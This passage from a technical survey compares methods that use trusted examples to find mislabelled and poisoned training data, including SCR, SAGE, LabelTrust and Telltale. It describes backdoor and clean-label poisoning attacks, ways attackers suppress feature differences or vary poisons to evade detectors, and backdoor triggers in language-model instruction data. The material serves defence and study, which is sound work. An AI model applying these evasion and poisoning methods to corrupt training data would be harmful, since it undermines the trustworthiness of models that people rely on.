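On the loan and income data, DUTI achieved better combinations of precision and recall than influence functions, a nearest-neighbour rule, and an older detector that had been given the number of errors to look for. But nobody had established which loan decisions were really wrong, so the researchers trained a classifier on 620 applicants over 25 and counted every decision that disagreed with it as an error. They did the same for income with a classifier trained on 2,000 men. The trusted labels also came from these classifiers. The results therefore show that DUTI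 can recover a hidden classifier's labels from 40 examples of them, but not that it can find unfair decisions.

The true digits were known. To imitate a labeller with poor eyesight, the researchers blurred the images and recorded a neural network's predictions as the labels. DUTI and influence functions both flagged the wrong labels well, and DUTI did slightly better. DUTI was clearly better at suggesting the right digit, correcting over half of the 133 errors within 200 flags. A third of the labels were wrong, so 200 images picked at random would also have contained about 66 errors, but the reviewer would have had to work out each correction.

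A model can also get a trusted item wrong when every training label is right. Zhang and colleagues describe three such cases:

- **The model is too simple.** If the true boundary between two classes curves and the model can only draw straight lines, it will misclassify some trusted items however good the labels are.
- **The trusted items lie where there is little training data.** The model has to extrapolate there, and may do so badly.
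- **The model overfits noisy outcomes.** Some outcomes are close to a coin toss, such as whether a borderline applicant repays a loan. A model that is too flexible will bend its boundary around individual results.

In each case DUTI still flags training labels, but all the flags are false alarms. An expert who checks the top of the list and finds nothing wrong should therefore suspect the model or the coverage of the training data. Trusted items can also be correct but useless. If both trusted Hogwarts students had come from old magical families, the biased classifier would have classified them correctly, and DUTI would have had no errors to correct.

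DUTI's biggest restriction is scale, because it retrains the model at every step. Zhang and colleagues put its limit at a few thousand training examples. DUTI also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

### Learning which examples to include

Golkar and Cho (2019), in *Task-Driven Data Verification via Gradient Descent*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. They leave the labels alone and give each training example an inclusion weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its loss. All the inclusion weights start at 1. They train a network from a random starting point, record the loss on the trusted set after every training step, and calculate how those losses would change if each inclusion weight changed slightly. They then adjust the inclusion weights to reduce the losses, discard the network and repeat the process from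 a new random starting point, which keeps the inclusion weights from compensating for the quirks of one network. At the end, they flag every example with an inclusion weight below 0.5.

A variant trains one more network with the final weights and flags the examples that this network misclassifies. Golkar and Cho tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, 5,000 trusted ones, and either 10 or 40 percent of the labels wrong. All the mislabelled images in a class were given the same wrong label. The variant had the best F1, or was within the margin of error of the best, in all four tests. In the hardest test, CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of labels wrong, its F1 was about 25 percent higher than that of the better of two simple baselines. One baseline flagged the examples misclassified by a network trained on the noisy data, and the other did the same with a network trained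 only on the trusted images. Flagging examples with weights below 0.5 did poorly when only 10 percent of the labels were wrong. Golkar and Cho did not compare their method with influence scores, so it is unclear whether it would beat self-influence, which takes much less compute.

Golkar and Cho's method takes a lot of memory and computing time because the program has to trace the effect of each weight through all of training. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of training steps, and computing time grows with the square of that number. They had to cut the trace after each pass through the data to fit even a six-layer network onto a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. They still trained the network 150 times, with 130 passes each time.

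### Learning the weights during training

MW-Net, which Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, introduced, adjusts the weights within a single training run. A second, very small network takes an example's current loss as its input and gives a weight between 0 and 1 as its output. For each batch of training examples, the program does three things:

1. It takes a trial step with the classifier, using the current weights.
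2. It measures the loss on a batch of trusted examples after the trial step, and adjusts the weight network to reduce that loss.
3. It returns the classifier to where it was before the trial and takes the real step with the new weights.

When the program adjusts the weight network, it pushes the weight of training example $j$ up or down in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla L_i^{\text{trusted}} \cdot \nabla L_j^{\text{train}}$$

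where $m$ is the number of trusted examples in the batch. This is the same product of gradients that TracIn uses, so examples that TracIn would rate as helpful tend to gain weight. But all the pushes act on one shared network whose only input is the loss, and two examples with the same loss always get the same weight.

The network therefore learns a general rule for setting an example's weight from its loss. With random labelling errors, Shu and colleagues found that the weight fell as the loss rose, because a high loss usually meant a wrong label. When some classes were rare, the weight rose with the loss, giving rare-class examples more influence. On Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs with labels taken from sellers' text, the weight first rose and then fell as the loss increased, so difficult examples counted more than easy ones or probable errors. With 7,000 trusted photographs,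 accuracy rose from 68.9 percent without correction to 73.7 percent.

A rule based on losses cannot isolate the seaplanes, because once the classifier has learned to classify them as ships, they have a low loss, like real ships. MW-Net also becomes less accurate when the trusted set contains errors.

### Estimating how true labels turn into recorded ones

Gold loss correction, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the trusted set to estimate the corruption matrix, then trains a classifier that accounts for this matrix. It does not evaluate individual examples during training.

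Suppose the classes are cats and dogs. The developer first trains a classifier on the recorded labels, errors included, and runs it on the trusted pictures. On the trusted cats, it gives the label "cat" an average probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. On the trusted dogs, the averages are 0.1 and 0.9. These averages are the estimated matrix:

| True class | Recorded as "cat" | Recorded as "dog" |
|---|---|---|
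| Cat | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Averaging the probabilities is better than counting the classifier's top answers. If a classifier gives every cat a 0.7 chance of the label "cat", its top answer is always "cat", and the count would show none of the errors.

The developer then trains a new classifier, which gives each picture a probability $p$ of being a cat. Before comparing this with the recorded label, the program converts it into the probability that somebody recorded "cat":

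$$0.7\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)$$

Among pictures that are clearly cats, 70 percent carry the label "cat". Without the correction, the classifier would fit those labels best with $p = 0.7$. With it, the best fit requires $0.7p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.7$, which gives $p = 1$. The same calculation gives $p = 0$ for pictures that are clearly dogs, so the classifier learns the true classes even though the labels are often wrong. The program skips the correction for trusted pictures because their labels are already right.

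Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a better classifier and did not produce a list of suspects, but Bayes' rule can supply one. If the new classifier gives a picture a 0.95 probability of being a cat and its recorded label is "dog", the probability that the label is wrong is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.86.$$

A small trusted set can be enough if the mislabelled examples of each class mostly share the same wrong label. On a collection of house-number photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues trusted only one label in a thousand. Averaged over levels of corruption, the correction reduced the error from 51.0 to 19.4 percent when each class had a single wrong label, but only from 25.5 to 24.4 percent when the wrong labels were spread evenly across classes. On CIFAR-10, with labels from a weak classifier that was right 40 percent of the time, the correction reduced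 the error only from 28.3 to 26.9 percent with 500 trusted images, but from 25.9 to 19.2 percent with 5,000.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Suppose seaplanes make up a tenth of the aircraft and are all labelled "ship". The matrix then gives every aircraft a 10 percent chance of being labelled "ship". Because the actual chance is 100 percent for seaplanes, the new classifier can fit their labels much better by treating them as ships. Only the trusted seaplanes, which it learns from without the conversion, teach it to classify seaplanes as aircraft.

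Shu and colleagues compared MW-Net with gold loss correction, giving each 1,000 trusted images. The table shows test accuracy in percent. "Random" means that the wrong labels could be any class, and "similar" means that they were one of two classes. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data set and errors | No correction | Gold loss correction | MW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 53.1 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
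| CIFAR-10, 20% similar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% similar | 70.8 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% random | 30.9 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% similar | 43.0 | 62.2 | 58.6 |

MW-Net did better with random errors, especially on CIFAR-100, where 1,000 trusted images give gold loss correction only about ten per class to estimate its corruption matrix. Gold loss correction did better when 40 percent of the labels had moved to a few similar classes, a pattern that a corruption matrix describes well. A developer who knows that workers confuse particular classes has good reason to try gold loss correction first, especially since it is much simpler to run.

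### What the search costs

Gold loss correction needs two ordinary training runs and no second derivatives. DUTI needs second derivatives for its inverse Hessian, and inclusion weights need them because changing one weight shifts the network's parameters, which alters the gradient at every later step. MW-Net's calculation covers only one training step ahead, so it reduces to products of ordinary gradients, but it still adds work to every batch. Du, Li and Yang (2026) note in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* that even a one-step method with a standard approximation needs three backward passes (the calculations that produce gradients) for each update of the weights.

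Language model developers have nevertheless adopted the one-step approach. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) describes a weighting model trained by looking one step ahead at validation performance. *MetaOPD* (2026) adapts MW-Net's three-step procedure to weight individual tokens, or word fragments, when a small model learns from a larger one.

Looking further ahead used to be impractical for large models. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced a way to calculate exactly how the result of training depends on choices such as example weights, for models with billions of parameters and runs of thousands of steps. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used this method to weight about 155,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. They trained a reward model for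 a long segment, typically 5 to 10 percent of the full run, and calculated how each weight had affected the loss on a small trusted set. They then adjusted the weights and went on to the next segment.

With 6,796 trusted pairs on science, mathematics and coding, the learned weights reduced the loss on new pairs of that kind by 15 percent compared with equal weights. The final loss was 0.578. Methods that scored examples and kept only the highest-scoring ones, including TracIn and influence functions, reached 0.619 at best. Learning the weights by looking only one step ahead did significantly worse, which may explain some of the disappointing results of earlier weighting methods.

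Driss and colleagues also mixed in up to 10,000 preferences that the website collecting them had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. Using a separate trusted set of 3,000 pairs, the search lowered the weights of the flagged preferences, and in almost every mixture the reward model recovered the accuracy it had lost because of them. This is encouraging for anyone collecting labels from strangers online, but they did not report the precision or recall of the weights as a detector, and they tested only bad preferences that the website could already catch.

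Trusted examples can also be used for training, so Driss and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed number of them between training and guiding the weights. At every size they tried, using 250 pairs to guide the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them.

### Learning a rule once and reusing it

Weights learned separately for each example don't cover new data, so Driss and colleagues also learned a rule with 4,609 parameters that calculates a weight from a numerical summary of the text. They learned it using 50,000 pairs and a reward model with half a billion parameters, then applied it to a training set more than three times as large. The rule improved models with up to 7 billion parameters without further search.

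*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to the web text used in the first stage of training language models. It trains a network to rate each text by how much it helps a language model learn over the next two training steps. Training this rater took 58.4 percent of the computation needed to train one language model with a billion parameters. Filtering with it then saved up to 46.6 percent of the computation needed to reach the same performance, so the savings can exceed the computation spent on the rater after a few models. The rater learned to reject badly encoded text and scanning errors. However, its reference data came from the same unchecked collection as the training data, so it cannot detect a falsehood that is common throughout that collection.

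Learned rules can also fail in a way that a developer might not notice. Du and colleagues examined an existing method, ScaleBiO, which avoids second derivatives by training two copies of a language model. One learns from the training data alone and the other also learns from the trusted examples. If the second copy has a lower loss on a training example than the first, that example probably resembles the trusted ones. Writing $\Delta_i$ for this difference, ScaleBiO chooses weights $w_i$ to maximise

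$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight is on the single example with the largest $\Delta_i$. At first the weights separate good examples from bad ones, but with more training almost all of them shrink towards zero and no longer do so. Du and colleagues mixed school mathematics problems and unsafe examples in a two-to-one ratio, then checked whether the lowest-weighted third were the unsafe ones. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell to around 60 percent.

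Their remedy, TESS, first trains the two copies, then trains a small network to predict $\Delta_i$ directly, using squared error. This raised accuracy to 98.6 percent, and to 98.0 percent on examples the network had not seen. In a separate test of training-data selection, TESS took 13.4 hours, compared with 59.8 for ScaleBiO, partly because TESS could learn from a quarter of the data and score the rest.

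A second experiment is more informative, because telling unsafe requests from mathematics problems is easy. Du and colleagues gave TESS 100 trusted examples, each a harmful request with a safe refusal, and had it score two public collections of instructions and answers in which nobody had planted harmful data. They then trained three language models on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores. These models gave harmful answers to 54 percent of harmful test requests on average, compared with 29 percent after training on 1,000 random examples.

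A correctly labelled example can get a low weight because it does not help the model fit the trusted set. For example, if the trusted set covers only science and coding, a correctly labelled preference between two poems may get a low weight. To use learned weights to find errors, a developer needs trusted examples that cover the same subjects as the training data. Otherwise, reviewers will spend their time checking correct examples on subjects the trusted set does not cover.

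## Finding poisoned examples by comparing them with trusted ones

The methods described so far depend on the model's loss on trusted examples, and a backdoor hardly changes that loss. The road-sign classifier with the Post-it backdoor still recognises ordinary stop signs, and the trusted set contains only ordinary signs. Deleting the poisoned pictures and retraining would leave the trusted loss almost unchanged, so each poison's leave-one-out score would be close to zero. A search for label changes would find nothing to repair, because the model's predictions already match the trusted labels.

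A very small model makes the reason clearer. Suppose a classifier for stop signs and speed limit signs has weights $w$ for the sign's appearance $x$ and one extra weight $v$ for the sticker. It calculates $w \cdot x + v s$, where $s$ is 1 if there is a sticker and 0 if not, and converts the result into a probability $p$ of "speed limit". With a label $z$ of 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "stop", the gradients of the usual loss are

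$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - z)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (p - z)\,s.$$

Trusted signs have no sticker, so their gradient for $v$ is always zero. When TracIn multiplies the gradients of a trusted sign and a poisoned one, $v$, the weight that holds the backdoor, therefore contributes nothing. TracIn can detect the poison through $w$ early in training, when the poison pushes the model towards calling every stop sign a speed limit. But once $v$ has grown, the model predicts the false label, $p - z$ is close to zero, and the poison's whole gradient is tiny. Real networks have no separate weight for the trigger, but something similar must happen in any network that learns a backdoor and stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Self-influence should not do much better, since the model learns the same rule from hundreds of poisoned examples, and deleting one barely changes the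 loss on that example.

Influence scores can find poisoned examples when the reference examples contain the trigger. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) added a trigger to 100 handwritten zeros, relabelled them as ones, and scored every training image by its influence on test images with the same trigger. All the scores tested picked out the poisoned images. On a second data set, CoMNIST, only TracIn and a score based on the angle between gradients did. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) ran a similar test on language models, with triggers added to the end of instructions. Influence functions found the poisoned examples well with one trigger but became much less accurate as the number of triggers grew. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts remained more accurate.

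However, a defender who has examples of the trigger has already solved most of the problem, and could often search the data for the trigger directly. Usually the defender has clean examples and does not know whether an attack took place. The detectors below therefore compare the examples themselves, mostly through their features, rather than relying on the trusted loss.

### Rebuilding each picture from trusted ones

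SCR, Yang and colleagues' detector, first trains an ordinary network on the whole suspect training set. The network may well learn the backdoor, which helps detection because its features then respond to the trigger. But those features also respond to everything else that varies within a class, such as a frog's colour and pose, and this variation can hide the poisoned examples.

To remove the ordinary variation, SCR tries to rebuild the features $h$ of each training picture as a weighted mix of the features $h_j$ of trusted pictures with the same label. It chooses the weights $\alpha_j$ separately for each picture by solving

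$$\min_{\alpha} \; \Big\| h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \|\alpha\|^2 \qquad \text{with } \alpha_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

The term with $\lambda$ discourages putting all the weight on one trusted picture. The residual, $r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$, is the part of $h$ that the mix cannot reproduce.

Suppose the network describes a picture by three numbers, two that vary among ordinary frogs and one that responds to the trigger. The trusted frogs have the features (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Ignoring the $\lambda$ term, three training pictures labelled "frog" would give:

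| Picture | Features | Best mix of trusted frogs | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Unusual frog | (5, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Poisoned picture | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |

The unusual frog has a large residual because no trusted frog resembles it, so a large residual alone is weak evidence of poison. But pictures with the same trigger should all deviate in the same direction, while unusual frogs deviate in different ones. SCR looks for this shared shift by treating the residuals in each class as a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown point $u$. It alternates between estimating which residuals belong to the shifted cloud and recalculating that cloud's centre and size.

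This procedure returns a shift for every class, including clean ones, so SCR measures the length of each class's $u$, adjusted for the number of features, and compares it with the median across classes. SCR treats a class as suspect only if its adjusted length exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical deviation from the median. It keeps all examples from the other classes in the training set.

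Within a suspect class, each example's score is the component of its residual in the direction of $u$. In the frog example, that direction is (0, 0, 1), so the poisoned picture scores 3 and both frogs score 0. To set the cutoff, SCR rebuilds each trusted picture from the other trusted pictures in its class and scores it the same way. With 30 trusted pictures per class, the cutoff is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 1 percent of sound examples should exceed it.

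### How well SCR works

Yang and colleagues tested SCR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They ran twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, four of them clean-label. They ran nine on the other two data sets, leaving out three clean-label attacks that did not work well enough there to be worth detecting. With 30 trusted examples per class, SCR found at least 98 percent of the poisons in every test and averaged more than 99.5 percent on each data set. Its false positive rate averaged 1.96 percent on CIFAR-10, 0.43 percent on CIFAR-100 and 0.23 percent on Tiny ImageNet. It flagged nothing when the training data contained no poison.

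Each of the eight rival detectors failed against at least one attack on every data set. SPECTRE, the best of them on CIFAR-10, found 86 percent of the poisoned examples on average, even though the researchers had given it the target class and how many there were. On CIFAR-100, the best rival averaged 69 percent.

Some of the attacks target detectors that compare features. *TED-LaST* (2025) points out that poisoned and clean inputs need not have different features inside a network, and that attackers can suppress the difference. Adap-Blend, for example, adds "cover" pictures, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the trigger alone does not dominate the features. SCR still found 98.6 percent of the Adap-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10, while Beatrix, which also uses clean references, found 41 percent. These averages exclude an attack that Yang and colleagues designed against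 SCR itself and reported separately in an appendix. An attacker who knew the method would presumably try to keep each poison's features within the range that mixes of clean pictures can reproduce.

Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of SCR one at a time. Each cell gives the average true and false positive rates, in percent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
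| Full SCR | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| Class average instead of a fitted mix | 90.5 / 0.6 | 77.5 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 0.0 |
| Closest trusted picture instead of a mix | 18.1 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Size of the residual instead of its direction | 70.2 / 0.7 | 16.0 / 0.0 | 25.5 / 0.0 |
| No class screening | 99.8 / 47.1 | 99.9 / 56.2 | 99.8 / 63.0 |

The last row shows that without screening, SCR flags around half of all sound examples, although its cutoff should flag only about 1 percent. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR chooses the direction of $u$ to fit the training examples, so those examples score high along it even when the shift is a coincidence. SCR doesn't use the trusted examples to choose the direction, so they score lower, which makes the cutoff too low.

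Screening protects the clean classes from this problem but not the attacked one. The false positive rates look tiny because they are shares of the whole training set. On Tiny ImageNet, 0.23 percent is nearly 230 clean images. If they all belong to the attacked class, which has about 500, SCR discards almost half of that class's clean images. The same calculation gives roughly two fifths on CIFAR-100 and one fifth on CIFAR-10. The assumption holds in the one case Yang and colleagues illustrate, where only the attacked class passed the screening.

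The retrained model lost less accuracy than those shares might suggest. Yang and colleagues removed the flagged pictures and retrained the classifier. It was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the attacked class than a classifier trained after removing exactly the poisons, and its overall accuracy was within 0.4 points. The attack success rate fell to 0.08 percent on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 percent on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 67 and 60 percent after removing the same number of pictures from each class at random. The lost accuracy is acceptable for someone who only wants a safe model, but someone who wants to know which contributor poisoned the data would have to sort through many innocent pictures.

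SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class. If an attacker planted a different trigger for each class, most classes would have a strong shift, the median would rise, and no class would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work. SCR also probably would not catch a targeted attack with a single poison, like the dog picture that makes a model classify one fish as a dog, because one picture cannot share a shift with others.

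### Adding verified poisons to the trusted set

SAGE, the detector of Han and colleagues, can deal with targeted attacks of this kind that use many poisons, but it needs examples of the poison as well as of clean data. Han and colleagues argue that a detector with only clean examples has to treat every departure from normal as suspicious, while confirmed poisons show where the attack is. In their standard CIFAR-10 test, the verified set had 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons.

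Nobody can train a network on 22 pictures without overfitting, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It gets its features from a network trained on a separate data set, CIFAR-100. Han and colleagues trained this network by splitting each batch in two and predicting the labels in one part from the most similar pictures in the other, which teaches the network to place similar pictures close together. SAGE then uses the same kind of vote to decide whether a training picture is poisoned:

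$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if verified picture $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The similarity between its features and those of the picture being checked is $\text{sim}(j)$, which is at most 1. The scale $\tau$, which the network learns in training, controls how much more the closest pictures count in the vote. SAGE removes a picture if $\hat g$ is at least 0.5.

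Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to the two clean pictures in its class and 0.1 to the other 18 clean pictures. The poisons get 98 percent of the vote, although the clean pictures outnumber them ten to one. If the similarities are instead 0.75 to the poisons and 0.8 to the clean pictures in its class, the poisons get 34 percent and the picture stays.

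Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks without triggers, each aimed at a single test picture. The first was the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the second surrounded the target with poisons in feature space, and the third used poisons whose gradients pushed the model towards the wrong answer on the target. Each attack added 500 poisons to CIFAR-10, at three strengths. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them on average, and the attacks succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials afterwards, compared with 15 to 100 percent without a defence. SAGE removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, of which 35 to 51 percent were not poisoned.

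The defences EPIC and Deep k-NN use no verified examples. EPIC held one of the gradient attacks to a 5 percent success rate, the same as SAGE, but removed over 20,000 pictures, two fifths of the training set. Deep k-NN flags pictures whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. It often found fewer than 100 of the 500 poisons, yet attacks succeeded in at most 20 percent of trials after it had run. A targeted attack may fail without most of its poisons, so a detector does not always have to find nearly all of them.

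Classifiers trained from scratch on data cleaned by SAGE were about five percentage points less accurate than undefended ones. Removing pictures is probably not the main reason, because accuracy fell by about as much when Deep k-NN removed only 205 to 242 of them.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned examples. The attack's success rate fell from 30 to 10 percent, but this was a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials, which is too few trials to show much. The features come from CIFAR-100, and Han and colleagues warn that they may not transfer well to data that look different, such as medical scans.

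SAGE was less effective against backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10 after different defences had cleaned the data. Narcissus uses a trigger that the attacker optimises to resemble the target class as closely as possible. The Wicked attacks use simpler triggers, but the attacker selects which pictures to poison so that the model learns the backdoor more easily.

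| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 | 13 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90 | 27 | 89 | 81 | 7 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94 | 46 | 94 | 57 | 10 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94 | 34 | 94 | 76 | 7 |

FLARE has the lowest figures overall only because it removed so much data that the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 46 and 55 percent. SAGE kept accuracy above 92 percent and was the best of the usable defences on the three Wicked attacks. But a backdoor that works 13 to 46 percent of the time is still a serious threat, because an attacker can usually try more than once.

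SAGE's network has never seen the poisoned data, which may explain the difference from SCR. SCR takes its features from a network that has learned the trigger and responds strongly to it, while SAGE's network may respond to a faint trigger as it would to any other pattern in the picture. However, an attacker cannot influence SAGE's network by poisoning the training set. The two detectors have not been tested on the same attacks under the same conditions, and on CIFAR-10, SCR had 300 trusted pictures while SAGE had 22.

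The figure of 22 also understates the work. If 1 percent of the pictures are poisoned, even an inspector who never makes a mistake must check about 200 random pictures to find two poisons, and people often miss clean-label poisons. SAGE also assumes that the poisons resemble one another. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could vary them more, which would make each poison somewhat less effective, but they did not test this or any other attack designed to evade SAGE.

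### Comparing pictures in pairs

*Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores* (Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko, 2024) introduced LabelTrust, which checks whether a picture looks like other pictures with its label. It uses a Siamese network, which processes two pictures with identical copies of one network and estimates the probability that they belong to the same class. Training on pairs gives the network more examples from a small trusted set. Ten trusted pictures in each of ten classes make 450 different pairs from the same class and 4,500 from different classes.

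To check a training picture, LabelTrust uses a network to compare it with every trusted picture of its recorded class, then averages the scores. A handwritten 7 with a trigger and the label "0" gets a low score because it still looks like a 7 and the network has never learned to associate the trigger with zeros. An accidentally mislabelled 7 also gets a low score because it looks like a 7, so LabelTrust can catch both mislabelled examples and backdoors with false labels.

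This method is poor at catching poisoned examples with correct labels. When Krauß and colleagues used it to look for clean-label backdoor examples in training data, it caught only 4.64 percent. They suggest also running it on the finished model's predictions. If a trigger makes the model label a picture of a 7 as "0", the picture does not match the trusted zeros, and the low score is a warning.

In their main cleaning test, Krauß and colleagues put a trigger on 5,625 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. They kept only images that scored at least 0.99 and retrained a classifier on them. Then they added five more clean images per class to the trusted set, trained a new Siamese network, and checked all 60,000 images again.

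| Trusted pictures per class | Poisons missed | Sound pictures set aside | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 16,667 | 3.4% |
| 15 | 17 | 13,193 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 37 | 7,210 | 50.7% |
| 25 | 34 | 7,371 | 20.6% |
| 30 | 16 | 7,364 | 2.7% |
| 35 | 10 | 4,366 | 6.8% |

In the third round, LabelTrust found 99.3 percent of the poisons, but the backdoor still worked half the time. The 37 poisons it missed were less than 0.1 percent of the remaining pictures. In the round where it missed 34, the backdoor worked much less often, so the number missed is only a rough guide to how well the attack works.

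LabelTrust also discards a lot of sound data, and digits are an easy case. On colour photographs of scenes, with ten trusted pictures per class, 85 percent of sound pictures scored below the 0.99 cutoff. A cutoff of 0.01 still rejected 30 percent of them and caught 97 percent of the pictures with triggers. Scenes of the same kind vary too much for ten examples to represent them. Krauß and colleagues recommend splitting varied classes into subclasses or adding more trusted pictures.

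### Detecting poison without trusted examples

Many detectors need no trusted set, but they have to make assumptions about the attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) proved in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without some information about how the training data ought to look, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose 1 percent of the pictures in a collection have a small watermark, and all the watermarked ones are labelled "ship". The training data would be the same whether an attacker planted the watermark or it belongs to a photographer who took many pictures of ships.

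Detectors commonly assume that poisons are a minority of their class. Activation Clustering, for example, splits the features of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a detector of this type that did not flag groups above 35 percent of a class. The detector worked on chest X-rays, where poisons made up 28 percent of the target class. It flagged nothing on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had altered only 10 percent of the training set but had given all those pictures the same label, so they made up half of that class.

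Another assumption is that networks learn backdoors quickly, because a trigger is simpler to recognise than an object such as a frog. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, for nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on poisons than on clean examples during the first few passes through the data. With more training, many clean examples also reach a low loss, so no fixed cutoff separates the two groups. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) deals with this overlap by keeping the half of the examples with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poisons, and retraining the network on that half while training it to get the other half wrong. Repeating this produces a network that specialises in the backdoor and can be used as a reference for finding poisons, much like SAGE's verified poisons, but without anyone having to inspect examples.

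Poisons do not always have a low loss, however. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found that Narcissus poisons had a higher loss than clean examples throughout training. So, often, did the poisons in partial backdoors, which work only on inputs from one class. Their own detector, Telltale, therefore makes no assumption about whether the loss is high or low. It assumes only that the loss on poisons changes over time in a different way:

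1. It records the loss on every training example after each pass, and keeps training for a while after the network has stopped improving.
2. It discards the record from before that point, because the differences are clearer afterwards.
3. It compresses what remains to reduce noise, then uses a Fourier transform to describe each record by the speed and timing of its fluctuations.
4. It groups similar records with a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance, so a clean data set can remain a single group.

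In a test on CIFAR-10, removing the Fourier transform lowered the detection rate to 83 percent and raised the false positive rate to 40 percent.

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two detectors that, unlike Telltale, use clean examples. Confusion Training mixes the suspect data with clean examples that have random labels. These labels stop the network from learning what each class looks like, but it can still learn the trigger. The examples it continues to fit are therefore probably poisons. ASSET trains a network to lower its loss on the clean examples and raise its loss on the whole training set. The two effects roughly cancel for clean training examples and leave the poisons with a high loss. Each cell gives the true positive rate and false positive rate on CIFAR-10, in percent.

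| Test | Telltale | Confusion Training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 95.5 / 0.6 | 12.0 / 8.3 | 90.7 / 1.5 |
| Partial backdoor | 97.6 / 0.5 | 96.8 / 2.4 | 73.4 / 37.5 |
| Adap-Blend | 95.3 / 2.0 | 93.5 / 4.9 | 65.3 / 24.6 |
| No poison | – / 1.2 | – / 6.6 | – / 37.0 |

Having clean examples thus does not guarantee better detection. *RPP* (2026), which compares many detectors on ten attacks, also finds that Confusion Training is weak against Narcissus. Confusion Training found at least 82 percent of the poisons in each of the other nine attacks but only 22 percent of the Narcissus poisons, of which ASSET found 92 percent. An optimised trigger looks so much like the target class that the random labels probably disrupt how the model learns the trigger too.

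Another advantage of Telltale is that it needs only a loss, so it also works on sound, text and tasks with numerical answers. In a test where the model estimated people's ages from photographs, Telltale found all the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 0.04 percent. However, it needs dozens of passes through the data and the loss on every example after each pass. It also flagged 1.24 percent of a clean CIFAR-10, about 620 pictures, while SCR flagged none. Without trusted examples, a defender who sees such flags cannot easily tell whether an attack took place.

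Low poisoning rates make this harder. The Narcissus attack used only 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures. Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean pictures (a false positive rate of 0.61 percent), so only about 7 percent of the flagged pictures were poisoned. That is still far better than inspecting pictures at random, since only one in 2,000 is poisoned. A developer could run a detector like Telltale first, have experts inspect the flagged pictures, and give the confirmed poisons to SAGE. None of these papers tests that combination, and it would work only if the experts could recognise the poisons.

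## How many trusted examples are needed, and which ones

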